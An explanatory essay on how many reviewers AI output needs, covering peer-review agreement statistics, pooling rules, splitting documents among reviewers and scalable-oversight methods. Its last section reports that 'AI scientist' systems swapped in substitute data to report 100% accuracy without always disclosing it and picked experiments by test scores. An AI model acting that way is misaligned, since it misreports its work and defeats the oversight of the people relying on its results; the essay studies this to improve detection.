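Even a perfectly reliable average can be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers according to how many references they contain. The committees would agree completely, but their decisions would be worthless. Real reviews may have a milder version of this problem. Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator, perhaps because they could all count the same publications and grants. Reviewers can easily agree on these counts even if the counts don't identify good research.

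The Spearman–Brown formula does not separate quality from an error that all reviewers share. Suppose the true quality of a set of AI outputs has a variance of 1, all reviewers overrate long, confident answers to the same degree, which adds 1, and each reviewer's own errors add 2. A single reviewer's ICC is then (1 + 1) / 4, or 0.5, because the shared error counts as a difference between the outputs. The average of ten reviewers has a reliability of 0.91, but its correlation with true quality is 0.67. An unlimited number of reviewers would raise that correlation only to 0.71.

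### A lottery or a filter

Some people conclude from these results that peer review is close to arbitrary. Cole and colleagues wrote that "the luck of the reviewer draw" determined about half of a proposal's fate, and Pier and colleagues concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the research. An experiment by Peters and Ceci (1982) seems to go further. They resubmitted 12 published psychology papers to the journals that had published them. Three journals noticed, and eight of the other nine rejected the paper. Boudreau points out that these journals rejected about 80% of submissions anyway, so a lottery would have rejected about seven of the nine. But nine papers is a small sample, and Peters and Ceci had also substituted fictitious authors at invented institutions such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", which probably put some reviewers off.

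The NeurIPS experiments are much better evidence, and they show that review decisions are not purely random. The psychologist Stevan Harnad also objected to how Cole and colleagues presented their results, arguing that counting "reversals" only dramatised a respectable correlation, that more reviewers would raise it, and that some disagreement between scientists is useful.

The main alternative is Boudreau's view that peer review is a better filter than a ranking method. Some of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because when approval is rare, reviewers will agree more often on rejections than on approvals even if bad work is no easier to recognise. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, for example, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. At NeurIPS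 in 2021, a second committee confirmed 85% of rejections and only 49% of acceptances, but chance would have given 77% and 23%. For both rejections and acceptances, agreement was about 34% of the way from chance to perfect, so relative to chance the committees were no better at agreeing on bad papers than on good ones.

Boudreau also says the NSF and NIH studies show that reviewers reliably identify proposals well below the funding line. But by Boudreau's own account, the unfunded NSF proposals were competitive and near the line, and all the NIH projects eventually won funding, so neither study included many proposals that a filter should stop.

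Later citations provide better evidence. Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often the 2014 submissions had been cited. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but real (0.22). The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but these results suggest that reviewers could partly tell which of the weaker papers were worst and could hardly predict which of the better ones would matter most.

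Agreement also fell when the committees had to be more selective. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that the committees disagreed 35% less often than they would have by chance when accepting about a third of papers, but only 8% less often when choosing the top 3% for special presentation. Some decline is normal with any noisy score, because a small error can move a paper in or out of a very small group. For the same reason, picking out the worst 3% might be just as hard.

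The filter interpretation is still more convincing, if "unacceptable" means work with many or obvious faults. Baxt's reviewers seldom recommended accepting a very faulty manuscript, but the same filter would usually let through a report that looked good but had one serious mistake.

Reviewers can also disagree because they know different things. Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists disagreed more than general panel members, by about 15% of the average, though the researchers had expected the opposite. Specialists may notice problems that informed people reasonably disagree about, but funders may also send them the harder applications. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* reports that when the organisers asked committee members why their decisions had differed, 48% of the answers described a borderline paper with no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found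 an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. Kappa counts both kinds of split decision equally. For someone checking AI output, a disagreement about an incorrect proof may be the most valuable thing the reviewers produce, whereas a split over a borderline report hardly matters.

### What to ask people who check AI output

It is usually best to ask reviewers for a list of specific defects, with the location of each and an explanation of what is wrong. A second person can check whether a reported defect is real, but has no similar way to check whether a report deserved a 6. Scores also add a source of disagreement that a list of defects avoids. Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that individual reviewers in the study by Pier and colleagues were consistent with themselves but differed from one another in how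 they turned a number of weaknesses into a score.

Asking reviewers to list defects does not make them agree on what the defects are. In the same study, the ICC for weaknesses was 0.02, hardly better than for overall scores. But low agreement can be useful when reviewers provide lists. If two reviewers each find a different real error, their lists don't overlap, but together they have caught twice as many errors as either did alone. The organisation can correct both errors, whereas averaging two conflicting scores would have hidden why they conflicted.

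An organisation that needs a decision on each output can ask reviewers to pass or fail it against a written standard. "Does every citation lead to a real publication that supports the sentence?" is a better question than "Is this report of acceptable quality?", because two people who answer it differently can settle the matter by checking the citation. The ethics flags at NeurIPS show what can happen when reviewers are unsure where the threshold lies. Clearer criteria will probably not remove most disagreement, though. Hesselberg and colleagues recommend them but expect only modest gains.

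Scores may still help to sort outputs into broad groups, as long as nobody takes small differences seriously. In the NeurIPS model, a reviewer's particular opinion of a paper has a variance of 1.27. If three reviewers score each of two papers, and the organisers have corrected for generosity, the standard error of the difference between the averages is:

√(2 × 1.27 / 3) ≈ 0.92

If three reviewers score each of two papers, the papers' average scores would have to differ by about 1.8 points out of ten before chance became an unlikely explanation. The standard deviation of the papers' common score is only about 1.1 points, so most pairs of papers are too close for three reviewers to tell apart.

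AI developers also rely heavily on verdicts about which of two answers is better. Agreement on these comparisons is moderate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that the people ranking answers for OpenAI's InstructGPT models agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), experienced professionals compared work by AI systems with work by human experts in their own occupations, and agreed with one another about 71% of the time. If each answer in a pair is equally likely to win and there are no ties, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.46 and 0.42. The conversion is rough, partly because the GDPval graders could declare ties.

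These kappas are a little higher than those for acceptance at NeurIPS, but they come from a different task, and people still disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. A single person's preference is therefore weak evidence that one output is better than another, and even weaker evidence that the preferred output is correct, since both may contain the same error. Agreement could also fall as AI systems improve, because two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one.

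## Deciding how many reviewers each output needs

When reviewers return lists of defects, an organisation can merge the lists, and each extra reviewer may add defects the others missed. An extra reviewer adds less when reviewers often miss the same defects.

### The simple forecast

Suppose each reviewer finds a given error with probability *p*, whatever the other reviewers do. One reviewer misses it with probability 1 − p, and two both miss it with probability (1 − p)². For *k* reviewers:

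chance that at least one reviewer finds the error = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In the *BMJ* trial by Schroter and colleagues, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of nine major errors, so the chance p that a reviewer finds a given error is about 0.287. If reviewers miss errors independently, ten of them would find 1 − 0.713¹⁰, or about 97%, of the errors.

That forecast is too high because it uses the same *p* for every error. The *BMJ* reviewers noticed biased randomisation far more often than errors of context. Suppose instead that half the errors are easy to find, with a *p* of 0.5, and half are hard, with a *p* of 0.074. The average is still 0.287, so one reviewer finds as many errors as before. But ten reviewers find nearly all the easy errors and only 54% of the hard ones, or 77% overall.

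| Reviewers | All errors equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 49% | 45% |
| 3 | 64% | 54% |
| 5 | 82% | 64% |
| 10 | 97% | 77% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 89% |

To find 95% of the errors, the organisation needs nine reviewers in the first case and 30 in the second. Extra reviewers spend much of their effort finding the easy errors again. The chance that all *k* reviewers miss an error, (1 − *p*)ᵏ, curves upward as a function of *p*, so its average over unequal errors is always higher than its value at the average *p*. The simple formula therefore gives the best case for reviewers who work independently.

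The formula still holds for any one error when reviewers differ, as long as the organisation draws them at random from a large pool and *p* is the average over the pool.

Real reviews also fall short of the simple forecast. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used an AI model to split 2,319 NeurIPS reviews of 298 papers into separate points and match points about the same issue. A paper's reviewers, usually seven or eight, together raised 27 distinct issues. One reviewer covered 20% of these, two 35%, three 48%, four 60%, five 72% and six 83%.

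These percentages make extra reviewers look better than they are, because the full set of reviewers reaches 100% by definition. Most issues (81%) were raised by only one reviewer each, which suggests that many others never came up. Liu and colleagues use the numbers of issues raised by exactly one and exactly two reviewers to estimate that a typical paper has about 90 issues that more reviewers of the same kind would eventually raise. On average, one reviewer covers 6.4% of this larger pool, a committee of three or four covers 18%, and all of a paper's reviewers cover 31%. The simple formula, starting from 6.4%, predicts about 40% for all of a paper's reviewers. An issue here is any point a reviewer made, right or wrong, so these figures describe how reviewers spread their attention, not detection rates.

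### Thirty-nine discrepancies and 260 readers

In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), heart researchers at Imperial College London, tested a much larger panel on errors that nobody had planted. They approached 343 people at conferences and workplaces in seven countries, and 260 agreed to take part. Each read the same published study of a stem-cell treatment for heart failure, with instructions to check its tables and figures for discrepancies, meaning statements or results that cannot both be true. In one table, for example, a measure of oxygen use fell from 1,546 to 1,539, but the paper gave the change as −29.3. The researchers knew of 37 discrepancies beforehand, and the readers found two more.

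The 260 readers had 10,140 chances in total to notice one of the 39 discrepancies, and they noticed one 474 times, or 4.7%. The best reader found 26 discrepancies, but 161 readers (62%) found none. Most readers (82%) missed even the easiest one, a significant difference in heart function between the treatment and control groups at the start. Nobody noticed that the paper implied that a patient was in heart-failure class −24.8, on a scale from 1 to 4.

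If every discrepancy had been equally hard, the chance that all 260 readers would miss a particular one is:

(1 − 0.0467)²⁶⁰ ≈ 0.000004

If the discrepancies had all been equally hard to notice, the chance of every reader missing a particular one would have been about four in a million. The odds against that happening to any of the 39 discrepancies would have been more than 6,000 to one. About 12 readers would have noticed each discrepancy, whereas about 47 noticed the easiest. The readers were unequal too. If they had all been equally likely to notice each discrepancy, only about 15% would have found nothing.

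The 4.7% is a poor forecast of how professional reviewers would do. Half the readers were medical students, and the median reading time was 20 minutes among those who reported it. Only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the main tables, although that was the task. Many looked at the results for possible conclusions or compared the two groups of patients.

Even readers who had published research and spent at least the median time found only 11.5% of the discrepancies, and the median non-student reader also found none. The scoring was generous, since a reader who pointed out several discrepancies of one type in a table got credit for all discrepancies of that type in the table.

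The study covers only one paper, but the gap it found between easy and hard discrepancies is more likely to apply to other work than the average is. If none of 260 readers finds an error, each reader's chance of finding it is probably below about 1.2%. Even at 1.2%, an organisation would need about 60 such readers for a 50% chance of catching the error. Cole and colleagues think some discrepancies might take hundreds or thousands of readers. They found the impossible patient through prolonged analysis rather than a 20-minute read.

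### When reviewers make the same mistakes

For votes and scores, the corresponding problem is error correlation (*r*), or how strongly reviewers tend to make the same mistakes on the same items. An *r* of 0 means that knowing one reviewer's mistakes doesn't help predict another's, while an *r* of 1 means that all reviewers make exactly the same mistakes, so any reviewer after the first is redundant.

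Suppose each reviewer's error has variance *v*, and every pair of reviewers has error correlation *r*. The average of *k* reviewers then has an error variance of:

v × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

Reviewers with independent errors would have an error variance of v / n, where *n* is their number. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent reviewers that the panel is worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

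As *k* grows, *n* approaches 1/r and never passes it.

| Error correlation | 3 reviewers are worth | 5 are worth | 10 are worth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

This *r* differs from the reliability coefficient in the Spearman–Brown formula, although both are correlations and many textbooks use the same letter for them. Reliability rises when reviewers agree for any reason, including that they all see the same real differences in quality. High reliability is usually good, but high error correlation never is, because it reflects only the mistakes reviewers share.

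In the earlier example, ten reviewers who all overrate long, confident answers together reached a reliability of 0.91, but they are worth only 2.5 independent reviewers. The shared overrating accounts for a third of each reviewer's error variance, so the error correlation is 1/3 and the equivalent number of independent reviewers is 10 / (1 + 9/3) = 2.5. No panel of this kind, however large, can be worth more than three.

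Measurements of *r* for human reviewers of long documents are hard to find because computing it requires an answer key. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to a simpler task, in which people and AI models judged how short statements relate, such as whether one follows from another. The nine AI judges had an error correlation of 0.39 on one set of statements and were worth 2.2 independent votes. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, which implies an *r* of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 and a limit of 6 to 12 independent votes, however large the panel.

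The human estimate probably makes people look better than they are. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most people make would have counted as correct. The estimate also comes from pooled answers, with no record of who gave which answer. And reviewers have more ways to make the same mistake when checking a long report than when judging a sentence.

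The effective number of reviewers works for averages and votes but not for merged lists of defects. In the example with easy and hard errors, two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.22, so ten reviewers would count as 3.3 independent ones. Putting 3.3 into the detection formula gives 68%, but the true figure is 77%. Merged lists also have no limit like 1/r. As long as each reviewer has some chance of finding each error, enough reviewers will eventually find them all, though the number needed may be impractically large.

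### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for large panels is a theorem published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Condorcet assumed independence, meaning that one voter's being right makes no other voter more or less likely to be right. He also assumed competence, meaning that each voter has the same chance of being right and that this chance is above one half. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises toward 100% as the (odd) number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with 11, and 98% with 101.

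Reviewers of AI output may not be independent even if they never talk to one another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out, voters who have no influence on one another can still share evidence, methods, concepts and distractions. For example, two reviewers who read the same misleading chart in separate rooms are likely to make the same mistake.

Competence is the bigger difficulty. When voters are right less than half the time, the theorem implies that adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A reviewer can be right about most outputs and still be wrong about most flawed ones. Suppose 90% of outputs are sound and the rest contain one error each, and a reviewer wrongly flags 5% of the sound outputs and catches 28.7% of the errors. That reviewer gives the right verdict on 88% of all outputs but on only 28.7% of flawed ones. A majority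 of three such reviewers catches 20% of the errors, and a majority of 11 catches 6%. As more reviewers are added, the majority passes nearly every output, sound or flawed, so its detection rate approaches zero while its overall accuracy approaches 90%, slightly better than one reviewer's.

Later versions of the theorem allow for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between the two assumptions. Independence is more plausible when each type of case is considered separately, with everything that might influence the voters held fixed, but in some of those cases most voters will be wrong. In a version that accounts for these misleading cases, a very large group's accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the evidence points voters the right way, plus half the share in which it points neither way.

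The theorem still helps when reviewers are more often right than wrong on every relevant type of case. Reviewers may meet that condition when asked whether one specific passage contains an error, even if they don't when reading a whole report for errors, because knowing where to look makes the job much easier. The theorem therefore supports voting on whether a reported defect is real more strongly than it supports voting on whether a report has any defects.

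### Any flag, majority or unanimity

The rule for pooling reviewers' judgments can affect detection more than the number of reviewers per output, *k*. Suppose three reviewers read each output, and each independently flags 10% of sound outputs by mistake. The 10% is an assumption, because the medical trials did not measure false alarms.

| Rule for three reviewers | Detection, errors equally hard | Detection, half easy and half hard | False alarm rate |
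|---|---|---|---|
| Act if anyone flags | 64% | 54% | 27% |
| Act if a majority flags | 20% | 26% | 3% |
| Act only if all three flag | 2% | 6% | 0.1% |

A single reviewer catches 29% of errors. Requiring two of three reviewers to flag an error therefore catches fewer errors than one reviewer alone, and takes three times as many reviews. The majority rule does better when errors differ in difficulty, but only because it catches more of the easy ones, and it catches less than 2% of the hard ones.

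A second study by the Imperial group, *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* (Cole, Nowbar and colleagues, 2015), gives real counts. Three scientists separately read 100 trial reports, half of which had been retracted, without knowing which ones. They then pooled their findings, and a senior colleague joined them to examine each candidate discrepancy. They counted a discrepancy only if all four agreed it was real.

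Of the 479 discrepancies on the final list, 299 were found by only one of the three scientists, 78 by two, and 69 by all three. The senior colleague noticed the other 33. Acting on a flag from any one scientist would have caught 446, or 93%. A majority rule would have caught 31%, and a unanimity rule 14%. The 93% overstates the detection rate, because the total leaves out discrepancies that all four people missed. Leaving them out does not affect the comparison between the rules, since every rule would have missed them.

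The study also shows how to use agreement without discarding most of the errors. A discrepancy counted if the scientists agreed it was real once someone had pointed it out, which is a much easier test than requiring each of them to notice it independently. Cole and colleagues do not report how many candidate discrepancies they rejected, so the study gives no false alarm rate.

Liu and colleagues found no sign in the NeurIPS reviews that a defect is more likely to be real when two reviewers mention it, as it would be if false alarms were scattered at random. About a third of reviewers' points also came up in the other committee's reviews, and these shared points were right and wrong at about the same rates as the rest. An AI model checked the points against the final version of each paper, so some criticisms may have looked wrong only because the authors had since fixed the problem. Even so,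 the result gives little reason to use the majority rule to discard the two-thirds of points that only one committee raised.

The main drawback of acting on any flag is false alarms, which increase with the number of reviewers. If each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of sound outputs, ten reviewers will between them flag 65%. At 2% each, they will flag 18%. The extra work this creates depends on how long it takes to check a flag. If three reviewers each spend an hour on every one of 1,000 outputs, 100 of which contain one error each, the figures for equally hard errors imply that they will flag about 64 flawed outputs and 244 sound ones. If each reviewer says where the supposed defect is, a second person might settle each case in ten minutes. All 308 checks would then take about 51 hours, on top of the 3,000 hours of reading.

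In that situation, it makes sense to investigate every flag and act on the ones that are confirmed. Checkers will sometimes dismiss a real error, so the organisation will act on fewer than 64. Majority voting is more reasonable when nobody can easily check a flag and acting on a false one would do serious harm, for example by shutting down a useful system. An organisation that uses majority voting should expect to miss most errors that are hard to see.

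### Choosing a number

Each extra reviewer finds fewer new errors than the one before. In the example with easy and hard errors, the first reviewer finds 29% of the errors, the second adds 16 percentage points, the third adds nine and the tenth adds two. Suppose one output in five contains an error and a review takes an hour. The first reviewer spends about 17 hours for each error found. The second spends 31 hours for each additional error, the third 53 and the tenth about 260. An organisation can keep adding reviewers until finding the next error, including checking false alarms, would cost more than leaving it in. If other outputs of the same importance have not been reviewed, it should usually review those first, because a first review finds more errors than a second.

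Average scores also become more accurate as reviewers are added, quickly at first and then slowly. *Optimizing Peer Grading* (2025), a review of research on students who mark one another's work, describes one study in which the error in marks fell sharply from one reviewer to four, moderately from four to six, and very little after that. According to several of the studies it covers, students who have to do more than five reviews each may rush them. So if the same people do the extra reviews, *p* may fall as *k* rises.

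Adding reviewers to every paper can take a lot of extra time. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) simulates conference reviewing and reproduces the disagreement in the NeurIPS experiments. In the simulation, a conference with three reviews per paper accepts a paper ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% about 74% of the time. Eight reviews raise this to 90%, but reviewing time rises from six hours per paper to 16. For the very best papers, the five extra reviews raise the chance of special recognition only from 37% to 43%, because the judgements of the area chairs who choose those papers are also noisy. The model defines quality as whatever reviewers' judgements have in common, so it cannot show whether extra reviews correct a mistake that all reviewers make.

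Arbuzov and colleagues propose reducing the work of reviewing by having readers first rank short summaries, then giving full reviews only to the best papers. An organisation looking for errors can't copy this directly, because a report with a serious mistake may have an excellent summary. The more general idea of adding reviews where they could change the decision is sensible, but it requires knowing which outputs those are.

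It may be difficult to predict which outputs would benefit most from an extra reviewer. In *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2026) suggest that conferences use an AI model to identify likely borderline papers before review and give those papers an extra reviewer. In a test on 1,000 papers, 41% of the model's picks were borderline, compared with 30% of random picks. For a conference with 30,000 papers and 9,000 spare reviews, they estimate that this would improve about 24 decisions compared with assigning the spare reviews at random. Better predictions would help more. An organisation may also have a better guide than a model's ranking, such as how much harm an error in a particular output could do.

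After a few reviewers of one kind, adding a different kind often helps more than adding another of the same. If three ordinary reviewers each find half of the easy errors and 7.4% of the hard ones, together they find 54% of the errors, and a fourth like them adds six percentage points. A fourth who finds 40% of the hard errors and only 10% of the easy ones has a lower average than the others, at 25%, but adds about 17 points, because the first three have already found most of the easy errors and few of the hard ones.

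An organisation that hires reviewers by their overall detection rate would turn down someone who finds few errors but catches ones that others miss. To recognise such a reviewer, it needs to record which errors each person finds, as well as how many, and compare candidates on the errors its current reviewers miss. It can do this with planted errors, provided that some are of kinds the current reviewers rarely find. If a new reviewer mostly finds errors that the others have already reported, the money is better spent on a different reviewer or on outputs that nobody has read.

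## Dividing one output among several reviewers

If ten people each read a tenth of a report instead of the whole report, the total reading falls by 90%, but only one person has a chance to notice each error instead of ten. Organisations accept this when an output is too long for one reader or covers more fields than one reader knows.

An organisation can divide the checking of an output by section, so that each reviewer checks a few pages for every kind of error. It can divide the checking by type, so that one reviewer traces all the citations in the document and another recalculates all the numbers. It can also divide the checking by field of expertise, as journal editors do when they choose reviewers to assess different aspects of a paper or add a statistician.

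Each way of dividing the output can hide an error that a single careful reader might catch. For example, an AI-written report on a drug might exclude patients over 75 from the analysis in part 2, then recommend the drug for them in part 9. If the organisation divides the report by section, each reviewer may see only one of these parts, which looks reasonable on its own. If it divides by field, a statistician may accept the exclusion and a physician the recommendation, each assuming that the other has compared the two. Dividing by type of check works if someone's job includes comparing the recommendations with the patients studied. Otherwise, the error is likely to get through, much as fabricated citations did at NeurIPS.

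### The ceiling on reading in parts

Suppose 30% of the errors in an output show only when someone sees two parts together. Reviewers who each see one part can't catch more than 70% of the errors, however many reviewers there are. If *c* is the share of errors that need two parts, and *k* reviewers independently read each part and find each visible error with probability *p*, then:

share of errors caught = (1 − c) × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)

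With *c* at 30% and *p* at 29%, roughly the rate in the *BMJ* trials:

| Reviewers per part | Each sees one part | Each reads the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 29% |
| 3 | 45% | 64% |
| 5 | 57% | 82% |
| 10 | 68% | 97% |
| No limit | 70% | 100% |

The right-hand column is generous because it assumes that people who read everything find two-part errors as easily as any others. The Imperial College study suggests that having the whole document does not make people compare its parts. The 30% for *c* is also an assumption. An organisation could estimate its own figure by having a few people read some outputs in full and recording which of the errors they find would have been visible to someone reading only one part.

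People may read a short part more closely than a long document, which could make up for the loss. With one reviewer per part, *p* would have to rise from 29% to 41% to match one person reading the whole. With three reviewers per part, it would have to rise to 56% to match three people who each read the whole. Four people who each read the whole catch 75% of errors. Reviewers who read only parts could not match that even if they caught every error visible in their part.

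One way to remove the ceiling is to assign reviewers to pairs of parts. Ten parts make 45 pairs, so covering them all means reading 90 parts, the equivalent of nine full readings of the output. Larger bundles require less reading. If the organisation sorts the ten parts into four groups of two or three and gives each reviewer a different pair of groups, six reviewers cover every pair of parts with the equivalent of three full readings. One person who reads everything covers all 45 pairs in one full reading, so bundles make sense mainly when nobody can read the whole output.

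Most pairs probably don't need a special check. A summary draws on every other part, so an organisation might have reviewers compare it with each of the other nine parts, then check a few other pairs where one part relies on another, such as the exclusions and the recommendations in the drug report. This leaves some pairs unchecked but covers those where a contradiction would do the most damage.

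### Experiments with people who saw one piece

AI-safety researchers have tested whether people can do useful work on one piece of a task while knowing almost nothing about the rest. They call this approach factored cognition. If it worked well, people could supervise a very large task by breaking it into pieces that anyone could judge in a few minutes.

In an experiment that ran from September to November 2018, people solved programming problems in relay. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to a new player who had seen none of the earlier work. The groups solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player later described opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried and gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the notes took the full ten minutes. The same player made the most progress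 when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The choice of problems, the make-up of the groups or the software could also explain the difficulties, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method can work.

Dividing a report among several reviewers gets it checked sooner but takes more labour, because each reviewer has to do the same catching up. If anyone needs 20 minutes of background before judging any part, and each of ten parts takes ten minutes to check, one person can review the report in two hours. Ten people would finish in half an hour, but their combined time would be five hours, with more than three of those hours spent on background.

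Checking may be easier to divide than solving, because a reviewer can sometimes reject a step without knowing where it leads. Ought (2020), a research organisation that studied factored cognition, tested this with short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Participants who judged only the main claim distinguished true claims from false ones no better than chance. Adding one or two levels of supporting steps improved the results, because arguments for false claims tended to contain an implausible step that a participant could identify. The method still separated only some of the valid arguments from the invalid ones.

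Longer sound arguments may be more likely to be wrongly rejected, because false alarms add up over steps just as they do over reviewers. If reviewers wrongly object to 10% of sound steps and any objection is enough to reject an argument, they will reject 52% of sound arguments with seven steps. Splitting an argument into smaller steps makes each step easier to judge but adds more chances to object wrongly.

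Selective evidence is a harder problem. An argument might quote the one kind sentence in a hostile film review to show that the critic liked the film. The quotation is accurate and the sentence is favourable, so someone who sees only that step has no reason to object. Only someone with the rest of the review can see what the argument leaves out. The same ceiling applies here, except that the missing part is outside the argument altogether.

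### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Decomposition requires a task that can be split into smaller tasks. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* describes a method that keeps the task whole and divides the checking among experts in different fields. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to say that the problem is not heart disease. Many such judgments can be combined to estimate how often an AI system is right.

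Each question has *K* possible answers and one specialist for each. The organisers pick a specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's answer is right. A yes settles the question, and a no rules out that answer. Because the specialist is picked at random, every wrong answer is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

Let *A* be the AI system's accuracy and *q* the share of these ruled-out answers that the system had chosen. When the system is right, its choice can't be the ruled-out answer. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong answers, and the specialist has ruled out that particular one with probability 1/(K − 1). So:

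q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

A = 1 − (K − 1) × q

With four possible answers, a system that chose the ruled-out answer 10% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. The paper writes the same formula using the rate at which the system avoids the ruled-out answer, here 90%.

A ruling contains less information than a full answer, so the estimate is noisier. For *n* rulings:

variance of the estimate = (K − 1)² × q × (1 − q) / n

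With 300 rulings in the example, the standard error is 5.2 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for 300 full answers. Matching the precision of full answers takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many rulings, where K is the number of possible answers and A is the accuracy. That is 3.9 times as many in the example, and 71 times as many with 16 possible answers and an accuracy of 20%.

The researchers tested the formula on multiple-choice exams and classification tasks. On a medical exam, 300 rulings per run gave an average estimate of 92.7%, the same as the accuracy calculated from all the known answers. On a broader exam, the average estimate was 77.0% and the calculated accuracy was 78.0%, but the estimates from the three runs had a standard deviation of 12.5 points. The method did worst on a task that involved sorting a small set of Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. It put the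 system's accuracy at 10.8%, whereas full answers put it at 19.4%, even though the test used 15 times as many rulings as full answers. Combining the estimate from rulings with one from a few full answers, and giving more weight to the more precise of the two, usually produced steadier results than either alone.

These tests check the arithmetic but provide little evidence about specialists, because the researchers generated every ruling from a known answer. Real specialists make mistakes. If they rejected the right answer 10% of the time they were asked about it, made no other mistakes, and their mistakes were unrelated to the system's, the formula would estimate a true accuracy of 70% as about 64%. If specialists and the system tended to reject the same right answers, the formula would underestimate accuracy by less, or could even overestimate it.

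The method also assumes that exactly one answer is right. The paper suggests using it to trace software faults by having engineers from different teams report that a fault does not come from their component. But two components can each work properly alone and still cause a fault in combination. Every engineer might then correctly report that their component works, and nobody would find the fault.

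An organisation that wants to find particular errors should ask the specialist who covers the system's own answer, rather than one chosen at random, because a reliable yes or no from that specialist settles whether the system was right. A randomly chosen specialist exposes a wrong answer only when that specialist covers either the right answer or the one the system gave, which happens half the time with four options. Random rulings are more useful for scoring many systems on the same questions, since the organisation can collect them once and reuse them. The paper used rulings in a similar way to guide an automated search for better ways of combining AI models. The resulting designs beat hand-made ones on three sets of questions.

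### What the finished document leaves out

Reading the whole output is not enough when the evidence of an error is somewhere else. "AI scientist" systems run experiments and then write papers about them, so a reviewer who has just the paper sees only what the system included. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, examined two of these systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They asked both to work out the hidden rule that sorted sequences of coloured shapes into two groups, an invented task that neither system could have seen in its training data.

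In one test, the researchers secretly gave wrong labels to 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a system that followed the instructions should have scored no more than about 80% or 70%. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), an earlier version of the study, lists the results of every run. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of 20 runs. It had replaced the data with a smaller sample or with data it generated itself, and the finished papers did not always disclose this. The researchers found no sign that it had trained on the test data.

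The systems also chose which experiments to pursue or report partly by looking at test scores, which makes a method seem better than it is. To test this, the researchers gave each system five candidate experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. After the reversal, the AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate 49% of the time, up from 0%. Readers can't discover this from a paper that presents only the winning experiment.

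Luo and colleagues then had an AI reviewer look for five kinds of flaw, including undisclosed changes to the data, in a set of projects, half of which were flawed. Its verdicts were right 53.7% of the time when it had only the paper (guessing would give 50%) and 81.5% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

The earlier version covered four kinds of flaw and had somewhat lower accuracy, at 51.4% and 74.0%, but it gives the detection and false alarm rates separately for each:

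| Flaw | Detection, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Detection, with records | False alarms, with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable or easy tests | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Letting test data into training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misusing measures of success | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

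With the paper alone, the AI reviewer flagged sound projects almost as often as flawed ones. It was slightly more likely to report test data in the training set when there was none than when there was some. Also giving it the records improved its detection of every flaw. For selective reporting, detection doubled and false alarms barely changed.

Even with the records, if only ten projects in 100 had a flaw, just one flag in four or five would be correct.

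Human reviewers may not improve by as much. The AI reviewer was told which flaw to look for and could process long logs quickly, whereas a tired person might skim them. The researchers also planted some of the flaws. For the projects with test data in the training set, they changed the code and altered the logs to match, so the evidence was certain to be there. But the reason for the improvement applies to any reviewer. If a system discards four experiments and writes about only the fifth, reviewers who read only the paper can't learn about the other four, no matter how many reviewers are added.

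Records can also expose simpler mistakes. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Beel and colleagues, who evaluated the original AI Scientist and found wrong or invented numerical results in four of seven finished manuscripts. A reviewer with only the manuscript might find such a number plausible, but someone with the program's saved output can compare the two in a minute.

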